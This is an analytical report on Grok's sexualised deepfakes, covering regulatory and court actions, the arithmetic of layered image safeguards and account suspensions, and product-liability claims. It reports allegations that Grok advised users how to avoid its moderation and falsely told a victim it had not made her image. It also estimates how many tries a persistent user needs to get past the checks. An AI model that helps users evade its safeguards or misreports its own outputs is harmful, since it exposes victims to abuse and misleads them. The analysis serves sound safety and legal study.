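The share of revealing pictures fell from more than half to about 10 percent after the block of January 8, but how much of the fall the block caused is unclear. xAI limited Grok's account to paying users on the same day, so the people making requests changed along with the rules. X was also suspending accounts, several governments had begun investigations, and some users may have lost interest. Any of these could have reduced the share of sexualised pictures, and no comparable group of users kept the old version of Grok.

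X told the commissioner in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total X had halved. If X started from the CCDH's daily average, about 136,000 images a day would have remained. If it started from a quieter period, far fewer could have remained. Even a precise total would show only the combined effect of the measures.

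The failed requests in the Reuters tests don't show which safeguards worked. Only seven of the 24 failures came with a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases, Grok gave no response, returned a generic error or drew someone else, apparently an invented person. A generic error could come from a prompt filter, an output classifier or an overloaded server. Grok might have drawn a different person because of its training or because another part of the system rewrote the request.

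Comparing Grok with its rivals has the same limitation. The rivals' refusals show that other general-purpose chatbots could turn down these requests, but not which safeguards caused the refusals or how many harmless edits those chatbots also refuse. To measure the effect of one safeguard, xAI would have to run the same photos and requests through Grok with and without it, changing nothing else.

### What regulators have done

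Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. On February 3, it determined that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The investigation therefore concerns how X protects people in the UK from illegal content on its platform. It probably can't cover an image the man makes in Grok's app and keeps to himself.

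Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, but it had made no finding on Grok by October 14, when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). That day, it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed a problem with age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

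On January 26, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the case was still pending on December 3. It also reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

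A Dutch court moved faster. On March 26, in a case brought by Offlimits, it prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission. It also banned child sexual abuse material and barred X from offering Grok while Grok breached the order. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The order is preliminary. Because it covers generation as well as distribution, an image that the user never shares can also breach it.

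The companies admitted to the court that they had not tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because such tests would be prohibited. The court found this hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material.

In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued in November, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). New Mexico followed with its own suit by December 1, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

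In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI and X had broken privacy law by processing people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The commissioner rejected the argument that users alone were responsible, because the companies had built the tool and offered it commercially, and recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies declined to do so, and the commissioner can't compel them to comply, as JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) explains.

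The companies agreed to give the commissioner an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit must cover Grok's public account, the chat window inside X, and the separate app and website, and it must include statistics on how well the safeguards work.

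## Combining layers, and who can remove them

Hosted services usually run several safeguards on the same request. If the man with the holiday photo gets past the prompt filter, an output classifier may still block the picture. How often he gets past both depends on how good each safeguard is and whether they tend to fail on the same requests.

### When misses multiply

Take two hypothetical checks that each miss 10 percent of prohibited requests. The chance that both miss a request is

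P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two checks each have a 10 percent miss rate and fail independently, together they miss 1 percent, because the second misses 10 percent of what the first missed. If the second makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10 percent.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Say that both checks always miss a share s of prohibited requests, perhaps because neither has learned a certain slang, and that they otherwise fail independently. If each check misses a share m in total, it misses (m − s)/(1 − s) of the requests outside this blind spot, so

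P(both miss) = s + (m − s)² / (1 − s).

| Shared blind spot | Each check misses | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 2 percent of requests | 10 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 8 percent | 10 percent | 8.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 10.0 percent |

A provider that tests each check separately would get the same two numbers in every row. To find the joint rate, it has to run both checks on the same requests. The joint rate can also understate the danger from a persistent user, because a request that both checks miss works every time.

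Checks that enforce the same written policy share its gaps. If the policy prohibits bikini edits but doesn't mention leotards, every check will allow leotard edits. A provider can make shared failures less likely by giving the checks different information, such as the text for one and the finished picture for the other, or by training one check on the other's misses. If the second check caught everything the first missed, the rate at which both miss would be zero, which is lower than it would be if their misses were independent.

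### How OpenAI's layers work together

OpenAI ran the prompt check and the image check on the same prohibited images, so its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to compare a real pair of checks with this model. The row for independent failures shows the product of the two separate miss rates.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that were prohibited | 22.0 percent | 6.7 percent |
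| Prohibited images missed by the image check | 12.7 percent | 23.1 percent |
| Prohibited images missed by the prompt check | 22.8 percent | 52.2 percent |
| Missed by both, if failures were independent | 2.9 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Missed by both, measured | 3.9 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Prohibited and missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.87 percent | 0.84 percent |

In standard mode, both checks missed the same 27 prohibited images, compared with about 20 expected if they failed independently. The prompt check caught 69 percent of the images that the image check missed, where OpenAI needed it most, compared with 77 percent of all prohibited images. The difference is just small enough that it could be chance. In thinking mode, the two checks failed almost independently. A blind spot that OpenAI's AI grader shared with both checks would not appear in the table.

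The in-model safeguard and the checks were much less independent. Thinking mode's training cut the share of prohibited images by more than two thirds. If the checks had still missed only 3.9 percent of the prohibited images, about 0.26 percent of all images would have been prohibited and undetected. The actual share was 0.84 percent, barely lower than in standard mode. The training seems to have removed mainly the blatant images, which the checks would have caught anyway.

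Training of this kind still helps when the other layers fail. *A Safety Report* compares Google's image model Nano Banana Pro, which often turns risky requests into milder pictures, with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which relies more on blocking. On one benchmark, Nano Banana Pro's outputs were safe for 52 percent of prompts and Seedream's for 40 percent. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the output tended to be highly toxic.

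### What another layer costs

A harmless request has to pass every check, so false alarms accumulate as a provider adds layers. Two checks that each wrongly block 5 percent of harmless requests will together block 9.75 percent if their mistakes are independent. This combined rate is lower if the checks tend to make the same mistakes, but more prohibited requests then get past both.

OpenAI measured both effects in March 2025 on the image generator it had just added to ChatGPT. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares a system that blocked prompts and outputs with one in which the chat model could also refuse to start the generator.

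| Test set | Unsafe results, blocking only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, blocking only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by human testers | 4.5 percent | 2.9 percent | 5.9 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Automatically generated conversations | 3.1 percent | 2.5 percent | 10.1 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 7.1 percent | 6.8 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.7 percent |

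In the human testers' conversations, the chat refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusal. On the more realistic prompts, they had little effect on either. The human testers had tried to break the system, so their harmless requests were probably more borderline than a typical user's.

The tradeoff was somewhat better for erotic content. On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals reduced unsafe results from 2.9 to 2.1 percent and raised over-refusal from 8.8 to 11.6 percent. A provider might reasonably accept that tradeoff if a missed image could be a nude picture of a real person. It would be harder to justify for prompts about, say, religious satire.

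### The newer results

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting how often its whole system failed. Its adversarial test of Images 2.5, which has versions called Sunburst and Flare, included a category of sexual prompts.

| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4 percent | 89.1 percent | 0.52 percent |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5 percent | 84.5 percent | 1.04 percent |
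| Images 2.0 | 10.4 percent | 87.6 percent | 2.07 percent |

These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with one unsafe image from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. These counts are too small to show that Sunburst is safer, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown. If Sunburst did show one unsafe image in 193 prompts, its true rate on such prompts could plausibly be almost 3 percent.

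The "blocked" column combines refusals before generation, blocks on the inputs and blocks on the finished image. With an 89.1 percent block rate, the prompt check could have stopped nearly all of the blocked cases or almost none, so readers can't use the table to rank the layers. The table also leaves out over-refusal. The older card for Images 2.0 gives more information about individual layers, although its figures cover all kinds of prohibited content together.

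OpenAI has released a newer image model than Images 2.5. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6, released in November, which covers safety evaluations and safeguards.

In tests of Images 2.5, the system relied on blocking more for some categories of prompt than for others. Sunburst turned 87.7 percent of the hate prompts into safe images and blocked only 11.9 percent. For sexual requests the proportions were almost reversed, with most of them blocked. In the case of the man with the holiday photo, most of the protection therefore comes from refusals and blocks, which stop working if someone switches them off.

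### Suspending the account

A provider can use each block as evidence against the account. Suppose it suspends an account at the third block, and the man sends requests like OpenAI's sexual test prompts to Sunburst. On each try, the chance of a block is b = 0.891 and the chance of an unsafe image is u = 0.0052. Tries that produce a safe picture change nothing, so we can ignore them. Each remaining try ends in a block with probability b/(b + u). The man loses his account without getting an unsafe image if three blocks come first, so his chance of getting at least one is

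1 − (b / (b + u))³ = 1 − (0.891 / 0.8962)³ ≈ 1.7 percent.

Without suspensions, he would have a 50 percent chance of success after 133 tries and a 95 percent chance after 575. Suspensions make the existing checks far more effective without improving their accuracy.

This calculation assumes that tries are independent and that he opens no new account. If he can keep opening accounts, he needs about 40 for an even chance. Opening them might take less than an hour on a service that requires only an email address, but much longer on one that requires a new phone number or payment card. He may also learn from each refusal. If Sunburst's true failure rate were close to 3 percent, his chance of succeeding before suspension would be about 9 percent, even with one account.

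Suspending users can't make up for a system that rarely blocks anything. In the first Reuters test of Grok, 45 of 55 requests succeeded. Even if every failure had counted as a block, a user facing suspension at the third block would have had a 99 percent chance of getting at least one sexualised image first, and would have received 13 or 14 such images on average.

A three-block rule can also punish harmless users. If a check wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 harmless pictures a year will get one wrong block a year on average. If blocks never expired, that user would have an 8 percent chance of losing the account within a year. Resetting the count each month would cut that to about 0.1 percent. The provider could also count only severe violations, or have a person review each case before suspending an account.

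Some companies already vary the penalty in this way. Runway, which makes video generators, automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its rules, but under its *Our Approach to Child Safety*, it permanently bans users for any violation of its rule against sexual content involving children. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to ban an account and report it to NCMEC after a confirmed match with known abuse material.

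A pending lawsuit against xAI illustrates what may happen without such enforcement. According to Michigan Public (2026), the complaint alleges that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photo of his stepdaughter, taken when she was about 11. It also alleges that the company sent NCMEC only one report about her. If the allegation about the images is true, even a rule triggered only after the hundredth image could have prevented nearly all of them.

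### Who can switch off each layer

Results for a combination of layers apply only while all of them are running. Who can remove a layer depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Model licensed to another company's app | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | Provider | Licensor if the model runs on its servers, otherwise the app company | User |
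| In-model safeguard | Provider | Licensor, unless the app company may retrain the model | User, through retraining |
| Output classifier | Provider | Licensor if the model runs on its servers, otherwise the app company | User |
| Account suspension | Provider | App company, and the licensor if it can tell users apart | Nobody |

A host controls every row, so it can't blame a missing check on the technology's openness. It may still offer some customers fewer checks, as OpenAI does for developers whose apps skip the chat model. The 2025 tests give a rough idea of how much safety such an app might lose and how many refusals it might avoid.

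When an app company licenses a generator from its developer, the two companies divide control. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers that they are responsible for how their users use OpenAI's services. The app company knows its users' accounts and perhaps their devices and payment details, while OpenAI sees the requests that company sends. If the man uses such an app, OpenAI may be able to block his picture but may not know which of the app's users he is.

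To close this gap, OpenAI asks developers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a string that stays the same for each user. Developers can compute it from a username or email address without revealing either. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one user. Without identifiers, it would have to apply any suspension rule to the whole app. An app with 10,000 users might reach its third block within minutes, and a suspension would cut off all of them even if one person had caused every block. OpenAI says identifiers make one user's misuse less likely to disrupt access for everyone else.

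The identifiers work only if the app company is honest and checks who its users are. A company that sells nudification has little reason to help its supplier find the users who ask for it. The supplier can still run its own prompt and output checks on every request that reaches its servers.

Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that a perpetrator made sexual images of them with an app that licensed xAI's technology. Fortune (2026) reports their claim that the app was "a cut-out or middleman". Greenberg, in *Teenagers Sue Musk’s Grok Over Sexualised Deepfakes of Minors*, writes that the app allegedly offered Grok's image generation under a different brand. According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser, the complaint also alleges that xAI's own servers generated the images that customers of such apps requested. If so, xAI could have checked those requests and images whatever brand the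 user saw, though its liability is a separate question.

Sometimes a licensor instead gives the app company a copy of the model to run on its own computers. The contract may require an output classifier, but the licensor can't block individual images and has to rely on audits and the threat of ending the licence.

### What remains in an open-weight model

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked finished images, but Zheng and colleagues point out that anyone can remove such a filter once the code and weights are public. They designed their own erasure method to work against users who remove the filter but don't retrain the model.

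OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 illustrate how much this matters, although that model is hosted. If attempts were independent, a user in standard mode would need 344 adversarial prompts for a 95 percent chance of getting a prohibited image past both checks, but only 13 if neither check were running. In thinking mode, the number would fall from 358 to 44 without the checks. The two modes are about equally safe with the checks in place, but thinking mode is considerably safer without them. A developer that tested only the complete system would miss this difference and could choose the less safe mode if it later released the weights.

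With no provider counting his failures, the man can try 44 prompts at home as safely as one.

### Sites that distribute models and apps

Most users of open-weight models get them from websites, which can refuse to list models built for abuse. Demand for sexual material is large on Civitai, a site where people share image models and pictures made with them. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 6.5 million images posted there, in which the share rated above PG-13 rose from 55 percent in October 2023 to 73 percent in April 2024. In a larger count of 40.6 million images, the share flagged as unsuitable for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024.

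These figures suggest that a model altered to produce nudity can have a large audience on such a site, so the site's rules about models of real people could affect many users. The figures don't measure abuse, since most sexual pictures of invented adults are legal. People may also post their sexual pictures more or less often than their other ones.

A hosting site can check a model's name, description and sample pictures, and it could test the model before listing it. If a model is trained to reproduce one private woman's face and its sample pictures are nudes, there are few innocent explanations. A general model that can draw nude adults is harder to judge, because a user can combine it with a photo of anyone. The site can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a banned model may reappear elsewhere.

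App stores can limit access for people who would never install a model themselves. The alleged perpetrator in the Tennessee case used an app on his phone. A store can reject an app that advertises undressing people, and it could require any app that edits photos of people to show that it has working checks. The store doesn't see individual requests, so it has to judge an app by its marketing, complaints and tests. An app can block harmful requests during review and allow them afterward, and users who can't find such an app in the store can go to a website.

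There is little public evidence of how much misuse either kind of gatekeeper prevents. Both seem most likely to stop people acting on impulse, like the teenager.

### Does instantaneous harm require upstream safeguards?

When the harm occurs at generation, a safeguard that acts after the output reaches the user is too late. Prompt filters, safeguards in the model and output classifiers all act before then, so the timing gives no reason to prefer a prompt filter to an output classifier.

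For still images on a hosted service, checking the image before displaying it is early enough, unless generating the image is wrong even if no one sees it. If a provider can run only one check, this may be the better one, since OpenAI's image check missed fewer prohibited images than its prompt check in both modes of Images 2.0. But adding the prompt check in standard mode reduced the share of prohibited images that got through from 12.7 to 3.9 percent, which is a strong reason to use both.

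The reply fails when users watch an output while the model is still making it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that Runway built for live video. The system checks the user's inputs first, then sends frames to a classifier while the video plays and stops the stream if the classifier finds a violation. Each review takes less than half a second on average.

In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most of the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. At 24 frames a second, half a second is 12 frames. If one of them showed the man's colleague naked, he could keep it with a screen recording. Runway also checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, which prevents him from getting a clean copy, but by then he has already seen the images. A short delay before display would help but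 would make the video less responsive. Without a delay, live video has to rely more on the input check and the model's training.

Whether a safeguard acts before or after generation also matters less when the same person does harm repeatedly. In a case like the one involving an alleged 7,000 images, suspending the account after the first image could prevent more of the total than slightly improving the prompt filter.

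The best argument for upstream safeguards is that users can remove outer checks once a model's weights are published. A provider that hosts its model can put an effective check just before display and keep it there, but a developer that publishes the weights should give no credit to an output classifier, however good, when deciding whether the release is safe. The developer should measure how often the model produces harmful content with every outer check removed, and again after the kind of retraining that users can afford. If those rates are too high, it can keep the model on its own servers.

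## Safeguards as alternative designs in defect claims

The woman in the holiday photo could sue the colleague who requested a nude image of her. She might also sue the company that runs the generator, which chose the safeguards and probably has more money. She could claim a design defect, meaning that the generator was unreasonably dangerous even though it worked as intended. In the United States such claims usually fall under strict liability, so she wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. A court would first have to accept that an image generator is a product, and she would then have to prove that its design caused her injury.

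### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors rely on everyday experience, so they can decide without an engineer's help that a parked car shouldn't catch fire.

The consumer-expectations test is awkward for image generators because the user and the victim are usually different people. A man who asks for a nude image and gets one has no complaint about the product. The woman in the image may never have used the generator, but California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. She can argue that people who post holiday photos don't expect a mainstream chatbot to turn them into nude images. The company can answer that ordinary people have no settled expectations about image filters.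 If a California judge agreed with the company, the jury would have to use the risk-utility test instead.

Under that test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. Baldocchi writes in *Defective by Design* that New York's version requires the plaintiff to show that the product was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

Design defect claims often depend on whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design whose omission made the product unreasonably dangerous. Many states require the plaintiff to propose one. In California, by contrast, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors there can still consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would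 have had.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent h harmful images and wrongly block k permissible ones. If H is the harm from one harmful image, U the value of one permissible image and C the cost of running the safeguard, it is worth having when

hH > kU + C.

Nobody can put an exact figure on H, and courts don't ask jurors to do this calculation. But most of the evidence in a case like this bears on one of these terms. Plaintiffs want to show that h and H are large, and companies want to show that k, U and C are.

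### What Jane Doe alleges

On January 23, 2026, a South Carolina woman sued xAI as Jane Doe in federal court in California. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that her law firm, Berger Montague, filed in *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, she posted a photo of herself fully clothed on X on January 2 and found the next morning that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini.

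Design defect is the first of eleven claims in the complaint, and the others include negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy. The plaintiff's lawyers propose seven safeguards and practices as alternative designs and describe most of them as standard in the industry.

| Alternative design | What xAI allegedly did instead | Alleged to have prevented the images from being created |
|---|---|---|
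| Data filtering | Did not filter training data as OpenAI and Google do | Yes |
| Red teaming (outside experts try to defeat the safeguards before release) | Did not do this appropriately | Yes |
| Prompt filtering | Did not properly filter requests on X | Yes |
| System prompts that forbid deepfakes | Told Grok it had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless instructions outside its core policies specified them | No |
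| Image classifier | Used none, or used one ineffectively | Yes |
| No automatic posting | Let Grok post the edited images publicly | No |
| Deletion on request | Did not enable Grok to delete its own posts | No |

For each "yes" in the table, Berger Montague alleges that the deepfakes "would never have been created" if xAI had done what its competitors do. In a civil case, Doe has to show only that a safeguard would more likely than not have prevented her injury, which is a weaker claim.

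### Would each safeguard have prevented the image?

Data filtering has the weakest causal link to Doe's image. Training data stripped of nudity and abuse still contains many beach photos, from which the model can learn what a bikini looks like, and the user supplied Doe's face and body. Filtering might have prevented some of the more explicit pictures that other users requested, but the child-filtering experiments by Creţu and colleagues make this doubtful, because their filtered models still produced the substitute target within about 12 tries.

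A newer proposed class action alleges instead that xAI reuses Grok's abusive outputs as training material, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, excluding those outputs would be an obvious alternative design, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that excluding them would have changed what Grok produced from one particular photo.

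Red teaming would have helped Doe only if testers had found the problem and xAI had then fixed it. Finding it should have been easy. At the 82 percent success rate that Reuters reporters recorded in mid-January, three requests would have had a more than 99 percent chance of revealing the problem. The complaint also describes a public warning from August 2025, when a reporter got topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity. It is less clear whether xAI would have acted on the findings, since it had described this kind of misuse in its own privacy assessment and rated the risk as low.

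A prompt filter is a stronger candidate for an alternative design. The complaint doesn't quote the request that produced Doe's image, but a filter can easily recognise a plain request to put a woman in a bikini, provided that the written policy covers swimwear. The share of revealing pictures in Grok's public posts fell sharply after xAI began blocking such requests, though perhaps partly for other reasons. Doe's lawyers may not be able to use the block as proof of a defect, because federal rules of evidence exclude such proof so that companies aren't punished for making products safer after an accident. The judge could still admit evidence of the block to show that a filter was feasible, if xAI disputes that.

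Berger Montague doesn't claim that a better system prompt would have prevented the images, which is sensible because a system prompt only makes refusal more likely. The allegation about the prompt could still matter because xAI allegedly wrote a sentence that removed restrictions, rather than merely forgetting one about deepfakes. Lieff Cabraser, which represents minors in a separate case, alleges that xAI also told Grok to assume "good intent" when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl". xAI might say that it wanted to avoid refusing innocent requests, since many people use "girl" for an adult. But changing a sentence takes almost no effort, so xAI would need to show that the sentence had real benefits. Doe's lawyers would also have to show that the quoted instructions, which seem to come from files for Grok's chat models, affected image editing.

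The best alternative design for stopping an image before it is displayed is probably an image classifier. In OpenAI's tests, such classifiers caught most prohibited images and videos. But an ordinary nudity detector might have allowed Doe's picture because it showed her in a bikini. To catch it, xAI would have needed a check that compared the result with the original and detected that Grok had replaced her clothes.

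Without automatic posting, Grok would still have made the image, but Doe might have avoided most of the injuries she describes. More than 100 people saw the picture. She worried that her employer would see it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work while trying to get it removed and telling people it was fake. The user could have posted the picture himself, but he would have had to decide to do so.

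Deletion on request would have helped her less, though still considerably. She says she reported the image several times a day, and X removed it on the third day. She also complained to Grok, which replied that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't generate images. If Grok could have deleted the post within minutes of her first complaint, fewer people would have seen it.

### How persistent was the user?

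An alternative design doesn't have to prevent all harm. A car without seat belts can be defective even though some people die wearing seat belts, because they prevent many other deaths. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a leading summary of US product liability law, refers to risks that a safer design could have "reduced or avoided".

An individual plaintiff still has to connect the missing safeguard to her own injury, and whether she can may depend on how often the user would have tried again. The table illustrates this with OpenAI's miss rates for Images 2.0 in standard mode. It assumes that the tries are independent and that each would have produced a prohibited image without a check.

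| Safeguard | Blocks one try | Blocks all of 3 tries | Blocks all of 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check only | 77 percent | 46 percent | 8 percent |
| Image check only | 87 percent | 67 percent | 26 percent |
| Both | 96 percent | 89 percent | 67 percent |

Any of these designs would more likely than not have protected Doe from a user who would have given up after one refusal, but only the combination would have done so against a user willing to try ten times. The figures for a plain request are probably better, since OpenAI used prompts designed to break its rules.

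xAI might have records of the user's other requests, which could show whether he was persistent. But those records could also complicate a class action. Doe wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in this way, and xAI could argue that a court has to examine each user's behaviour separately. Her lawyers could reply that a design which stops 96 percent of attempts would have protected most members of the class, whoever made the requests.

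### Plain requests and deliberate circumvention

Manufacturers have to design for misuse they can reasonably foresee. A company that makes chairs, for example, should expect people to stand on them. A user who gets a sexualised image of a real person with a plain request breaks xAI's terms of service but doesn't defeat any safeguard, and xAI had foreseen that people might do this. Evidence that plain requests worked therefore supports a defect claim.

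Deliberate circumvention gives xAI a better defence. If a user needs hundreds of disguised requests, the company can argue that he caused the harm and that no reasonable design would have stopped him. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) quotes X's safety team as saying that people seeking such material had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some may have done so, but the Reuters reporters succeeded with plain requests.

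A company also can't use circumvention as a defense if its safeguard was too flimsy for foreseeable use. *Hoover v. New Holland*, the decision that Baldocchi cites for New York's test, involved a girl who lost an arm to a farm digger after its owner had removed a damaged safety shield. The manufacturer blamed the removal, but New York's highest court upheld the verdict for her because she had presented evidence that the shield was not durable enough for normal use. By analogy, a plaintiff might argue that a filter is defective if a user can get past it by changing one word.

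According to Claims Journal, Virginia's lawsuit alleges that state investigators found Grok itself advising users to avoid the words that triggered its moderation. If Virginia can prove this, it could damage the circumvention defence even more, because xAI will have trouble blaming users who took the advice.

xAI has also tried to make a user pay. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company's July lawsuit against a user, filed in Texas, relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which he would cover its costs when his victims sue. The terms expressly prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons". In the same filing, xAI stated that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests.

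These figures are evidence that xAI enforces its rules, but a plaintiff could also use them to show how often people tried to break those rules. Many of the suspensions and arrests presumably came after Grok had made an image. The indemnity clause also doesn't help the victim, who never agreed to it and still has to win her own case. If she wins, xAI has to pay her even if the user can't afford to reimburse it.

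### When removal comes too late

A company that removes images quickly can argue that its design was reasonable as a whole. This may be a good defence for a fake flood photo, but it is much weaker when the harm occurs at generation, because even instant removal does not remedy part of the injury.

*Doe v. X.AI Corp.* now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Three use X and found altered images of themselves there, so faster removal could have helped them. The fourth, who calls herself South Carolina Roe, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so faster removal there could not have helped her. She learned of the case in February, when her father was arrested on charges of possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material.

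Neither a ban on automatic posting nor a deletion tool on X would have protected her. Her claim has to rest on safeguards that act before display, such as a check on the uploaded photo or the finished image. If those would have failed, quick removal of posts from its platform doesn't help xAI. The more the harm lies in making an image, the more the lawyers will have to argue about prompt filters, training and output classifiers.

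Harm at generation can also create a problem for plaintiffs, because product liability law developed mainly around physical injury and property damage. Doe's design-defect claim lists lost time, reputational harm, emotional distress, harassment and loss of privacy, but no physical injury. A court might decide that these injuries belong to privacy or defamation law, which have their own requirements. This objection is strongest against a woman whose only complaint is that someone made the image. Women who never learn that such images exist will not sue, so a design that harms many of them may look safer in court than it is.

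### A model inside another company's app

The Tennessee minors suing xAI say that a perpetrator made images of them with another company's app. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser have brought claims under California law and two federal laws, including Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child sex crimes sue. The perpetrator allegedly traded the images on Discord, Telegram and Mega for sexual material of other minors. xAI runs none of these services, so better removal on X would not have stopped the trading.

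In many US courts, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product only if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this caused the defect. A company that sells ordinary screws isn't liable when someone uses them in a dangerous chair. xAI could argue that it supplied a general-purpose model and that the app company decided how to use it.

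This argument would be reasonable if xAI had given the app company a copy of the model with working safeguards and the company had switched them off. But the complaint alleges that xAI's own servers produced the images. If so, the missing checks look much like those in Doe's case. The app company may be liable as well.

One of the minors' lawyers said that the images would never have existed without xAI. The company can reply that a determined offender would have found another generator or downloaded an open-weight model. A later allegation partly answers this. According to Techdirt, the suit claims that the Wyoming stepfather chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". If so, he might well have kept looking had Grok refused. But if other hosted services would also have refused, continuing would have taken more effort and perhaps technical skill, and jurors would have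 to decide whether he would have continued.

### What the companies promised

Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon have avoided some of these difficulties by suing under consumer protection laws. They can win by showing that the companies misled people about their safeguards, without proving that a particular safeguard would have prevented a particular image.

The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, alleges that X and xAI told consumers they prohibited non-consensual sexual content while Grok was producing it. The city argues that residents who used X saw this content without looking for it, and that any photo they posted could become a deepfake. It seeks civil penalties, restitution and an order against further deception.

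Baltimore also alleges that Grok is the creator of the images because it determines many details the user never specified, such as a body's pose or what the image shows. This is a plausible description of how image models work, since a user who types a few words gets a detailed picture. xAI can still argue that the user made the choice that mattered by asking for a sexual image of a real person.

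Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Oregon adds two claims that come closer to a design-defect case: that the companies failed to disclose significant defects they knew about, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice.

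The penalties can reach $2,500 for each willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, so 1,000 willful violations could bring penalties of up to $25 million. The states also want court orders, whose wording could affect users more than any penalty. An order to stop making false claims would let xAI keep a weak filter as long as it described the filter honestly, but an order based on Oregon's unconscionability claim might require a better filter.

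Evidence about bypassing matters somewhat differently in these cases because it can show that a company's statement is false. If a company says its generator can't produce nudified images, a single success on a plain request disproves that, whereas a statement only that its rules forbid them would not be false just because of a few failures.

### Who wrote the prompt?

Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing in London's High Court over sexualised images that users made of her with Grok. Her claims are for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, so she doesn't have to propose an alternative design. But she alleges that the way xAI designed and trained Grok enabled it to make the images, and Claims Journal describes her case as one of the first to test liability for the design of an AI system.

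In its defence of October 29, the company, now called SpaceXSI, argues that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the images it left online because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious and implausible. It also denies breaching her data protection rights, arguing in part that it did not determine what users wrote in their prompts.

Asato replies that the company admits it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details". If so, both sides could be partly right, since the user wrote the first prompt and the company's software wrote the version that the image model received. A court could then ask whether the sexual details came from the user's prompt or the software's rewrite. If a user asked for a picture of Asato at a party and the software put her in underwear, the company would have little reason to blame the user. If the user asked for the underwear and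 the software chose its colour, the company's contribution would be much smaller. The original and rewritten prompts should settle this for each image, if the company kept both.

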